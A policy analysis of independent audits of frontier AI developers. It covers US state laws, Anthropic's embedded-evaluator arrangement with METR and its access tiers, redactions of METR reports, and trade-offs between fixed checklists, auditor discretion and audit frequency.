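In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use outside assessors, and to report serious safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to commission an audit. An auditor can still use these documents, especially the incident reports, to fill in an assurance map before starting work at the company.

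The 2025 version of California's bill SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in court. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, and that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

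Legal protection makes a certificate more valuable without making it more accurate. If developers can choose among certifiers, they have a reason to pick the most lenient, as factories in Gujarat could when they hired their own auditors. Enrolment would help exclude incompetent or dishonest auditors, which would fill one of the gaps in the White House accord, but it would not by itself stop developers from choosing the most lenient of those who remain.

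### Evaluators who stay

In a 12 September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. He also wrote that they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. OpenAI agreed to something similar a few days later.

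In negotiations over the details, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

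Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object in public | None named |
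| Third | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's filters in this area had an eleven-month gap, one of the worst known control failures, yet SecureBio has the narrowest access of the evaluators. Establishing that no other traffic bypasses the filters would also require logs. Anthropic has promised to consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

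Even METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Withholding customer data protects customers' privacy, but it also prevents the team from drawing a random sample of real conversations to see what the misuse filter missed. The team could instead ask Anthropic's staff to draw and label the sample under its instructions, or send its own test requests through the product.

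### What changes when the auditor is always there

A visiting auditor spends part of each visit getting accounts, finding the right people and learning how the systems fit together. Suppose that takes ten days and each check then takes five. Four separate visits would take 60 days and produce four checks. A team that stays needs the first ten days only once, so it can do ten checks in the same time. It can also do worthwhile checks that are too small to justify a visit, such as spending an afternoon finding out why an alert keeps coming back.

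A resident team can also choose which controls to examine after learning about the company, whereas a visiting auditor has to agree on a scope before knowing much about it. The resident team can look briefly at many controls and then examine the most worrying ones in depth. It may hear about a change from an engineer before anyone has logged it. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

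An embedded team risks spending its time on whatever its hosts are talking about and, like the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, trusting them on the rest. It should therefore keep a list of controls that nobody has mentioned and check a few each month.

Some measures against leaks could make embedding evaluators less useful. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work. The company would then see what the evaluators were about to check, and employees would speak less freely with a colleague in the room. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

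The parties also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR's team at Anthropic already works separately, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see what it does. This separation protects secrets but makes it harder to find weaknesses that companies share. If an embedded team had discovered in spring 2026 that a testing firm's machines were connected to the internet, the firm's other customers would have needed to know at once. Contracts should let evaluators pass on such warnings without revealing whose system they were examining.

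### More access, and more to leave out

Two METR reports from the autumn show how access affects what readers learn. Neither came from the embedded team.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and asked only for minor changes.

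METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on interviews with Anthropic's researchers, and on test scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of progress that the company provided. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though its chief executive was calling for a slower pace. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, tell readers that redactions had affected the evidence presented for them, and list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

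Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

That is a reasonable argument for this subject, though it is also convenient for a company preparing to sell shares. It is weaker for most controls, because a reader can learn that the filter was off for some customers, or that nobody tested a repair, without learning how to train a better model. Where a full account would help attackers, the auditor can delay it until the developer has fixed the problem. If two checks are equally valuable, the one whose result can be published is usually the better choice, because customers, insurers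 and other developers can act on it.

### A fixed list or the auditor's judgement

Commercial auditors want clearer rules. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could fulfil the White House accord with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, defined criteria, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of the assessors' work. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

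Both have an interest in the outcome. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Rules that favour accredited firms would bring it business and might exclude small research groups. She is still right that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

A fixed list of controls would make that harder, and it would let readers compare developers. It also protects an auditor from a client who wants to steer them away from a weak control. Its disadvantage is that it uses up days whether or not the listed controls need checking. The invented example with 100 days and five controls shows how quickly this cost can grow:

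| Controls the list requires | Best plan that includes them | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Isolation, release decision, weight security | 17.65 |
| Misuse classifiers | Classifiers, isolation, release decision | 16.25 |
| Misuse classifiers and weight security | Those two only | 8.60 |

Requiring auditors to check one particular control reduces the plan's value by 8%. Requiring two reduces it by half, because auditors then have no time to check isolation. A list of compulsory controls would also have been out of date in 2026, because few people writing one that spring would have thought to include a testing firm's internet connection.

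A good rule would have a short list of compulsory checks and let the auditor decide how to spend most of the audit days, but require the auditor to publish the reasons for each major omission. The list should cover controls that every developer should have and that are quick to check, such as a complete inventory of models and a reliable record of changes. The minimum standards due in January could serve as this list if the companies publish them and if they are specific enough that a company could be found to have failed them.

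A similar choice is whether to audit the whole company or one product or risk. Whole-company audits are better at finding internal models that the company has forgotten, but nobody has the staff to examine everything in depth. A contract can give the auditor access to the whole company but require it to examine only part. The developer then can't hide a system by leaving it out of the scope, and the auditor doesn't have to claim to have covered everything. METR's position at Anthropic is fairly close to this. OpenAI wants companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, which is more predictable for both sides but makes it harder to follow an unexpected lead.

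### Once a year or after each change

With annual audits, as in Illinois, nobody has to decide whether an audit is due. But with a major release roughly every 110 days, an audit of one model would cover the newest version for less than a third of the year.

Faults can also last a long time between audits. If an annual audit had been able to find the gap in Anthropic's filters, and its date was unrelated to when the gap opened, the gap would have lasted about six months on average instead of eleven. With quarterly checks, it would have lasted about six weeks. Desai mentions a new commercial product that combines an established examination of a company's data controls with quarterly retesting of its AI agents, which suggests the industry is already moving toward more frequent checks.

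Audits after each change would find faults even sooner, but only if someone notices the change. Anthropic's staff did not know that some contractors' conversations were bypassing the filters, so they could not have reported it. The annual audit is therefore most useful for catching faults that don't prompt an audit. A law could require one broad audit a year and let the auditor spread the remaining days over the changes that matter, instead of requiring the same full audit several times.

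### Whether outside assessment is good enough to rely on

Some of the strongest doubts about AI evaluations come from people who work on them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems become more complex. Each step from a single model to a product, and then to several agents working together, adds more sources of variation.

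These are good reasons not to treat a passed test as proof that a model is safe, but they apply less to many controls. An auditor can find out whether a test machine can load a web page, whether a filter is switched on for every customer, or who approved a release without predicting how a model will behave. Auditors who doubt the tests should spend more of their time on questions like these and on what would limit the damage if a model misbehaved.

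SE Gyges (2026) objects to the evaluators rather than the tests, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with close personal ties to the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

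The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. METR's finding about the pace of Anthropic's research suggests that METR will publish awkward results, but McCandlish agreed with much of that report, so it didn't test what happens when the two organizations seriously disagree. Embedded evaluators can find and report problems, but it would be a mistake to count their presence as a control in its own right until someone else can make a developer act on those problems.

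David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks fears about AI have become a panic. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the responsibility lies with the companies: "If you can't control it, then don't do it." He has invested in SpaceX, which now owns xAI, so he has a stake in how strictly the government treats developers.

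Sacks called transparency and audit standards a good idea, provided the auditors are truly independent and have no cosy ties to any AI company, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview reported by Bloomberg. His condition is close to what Gyges wants and stricter than the accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. Almost everyone with the skills to audit a frontier developer has worked for one, been paid by one or depends on one for access. A strict independence rule would therefore shrink the already small pool of auditors, at least until a regulator or a shared fund could pay them and assign them to companies.
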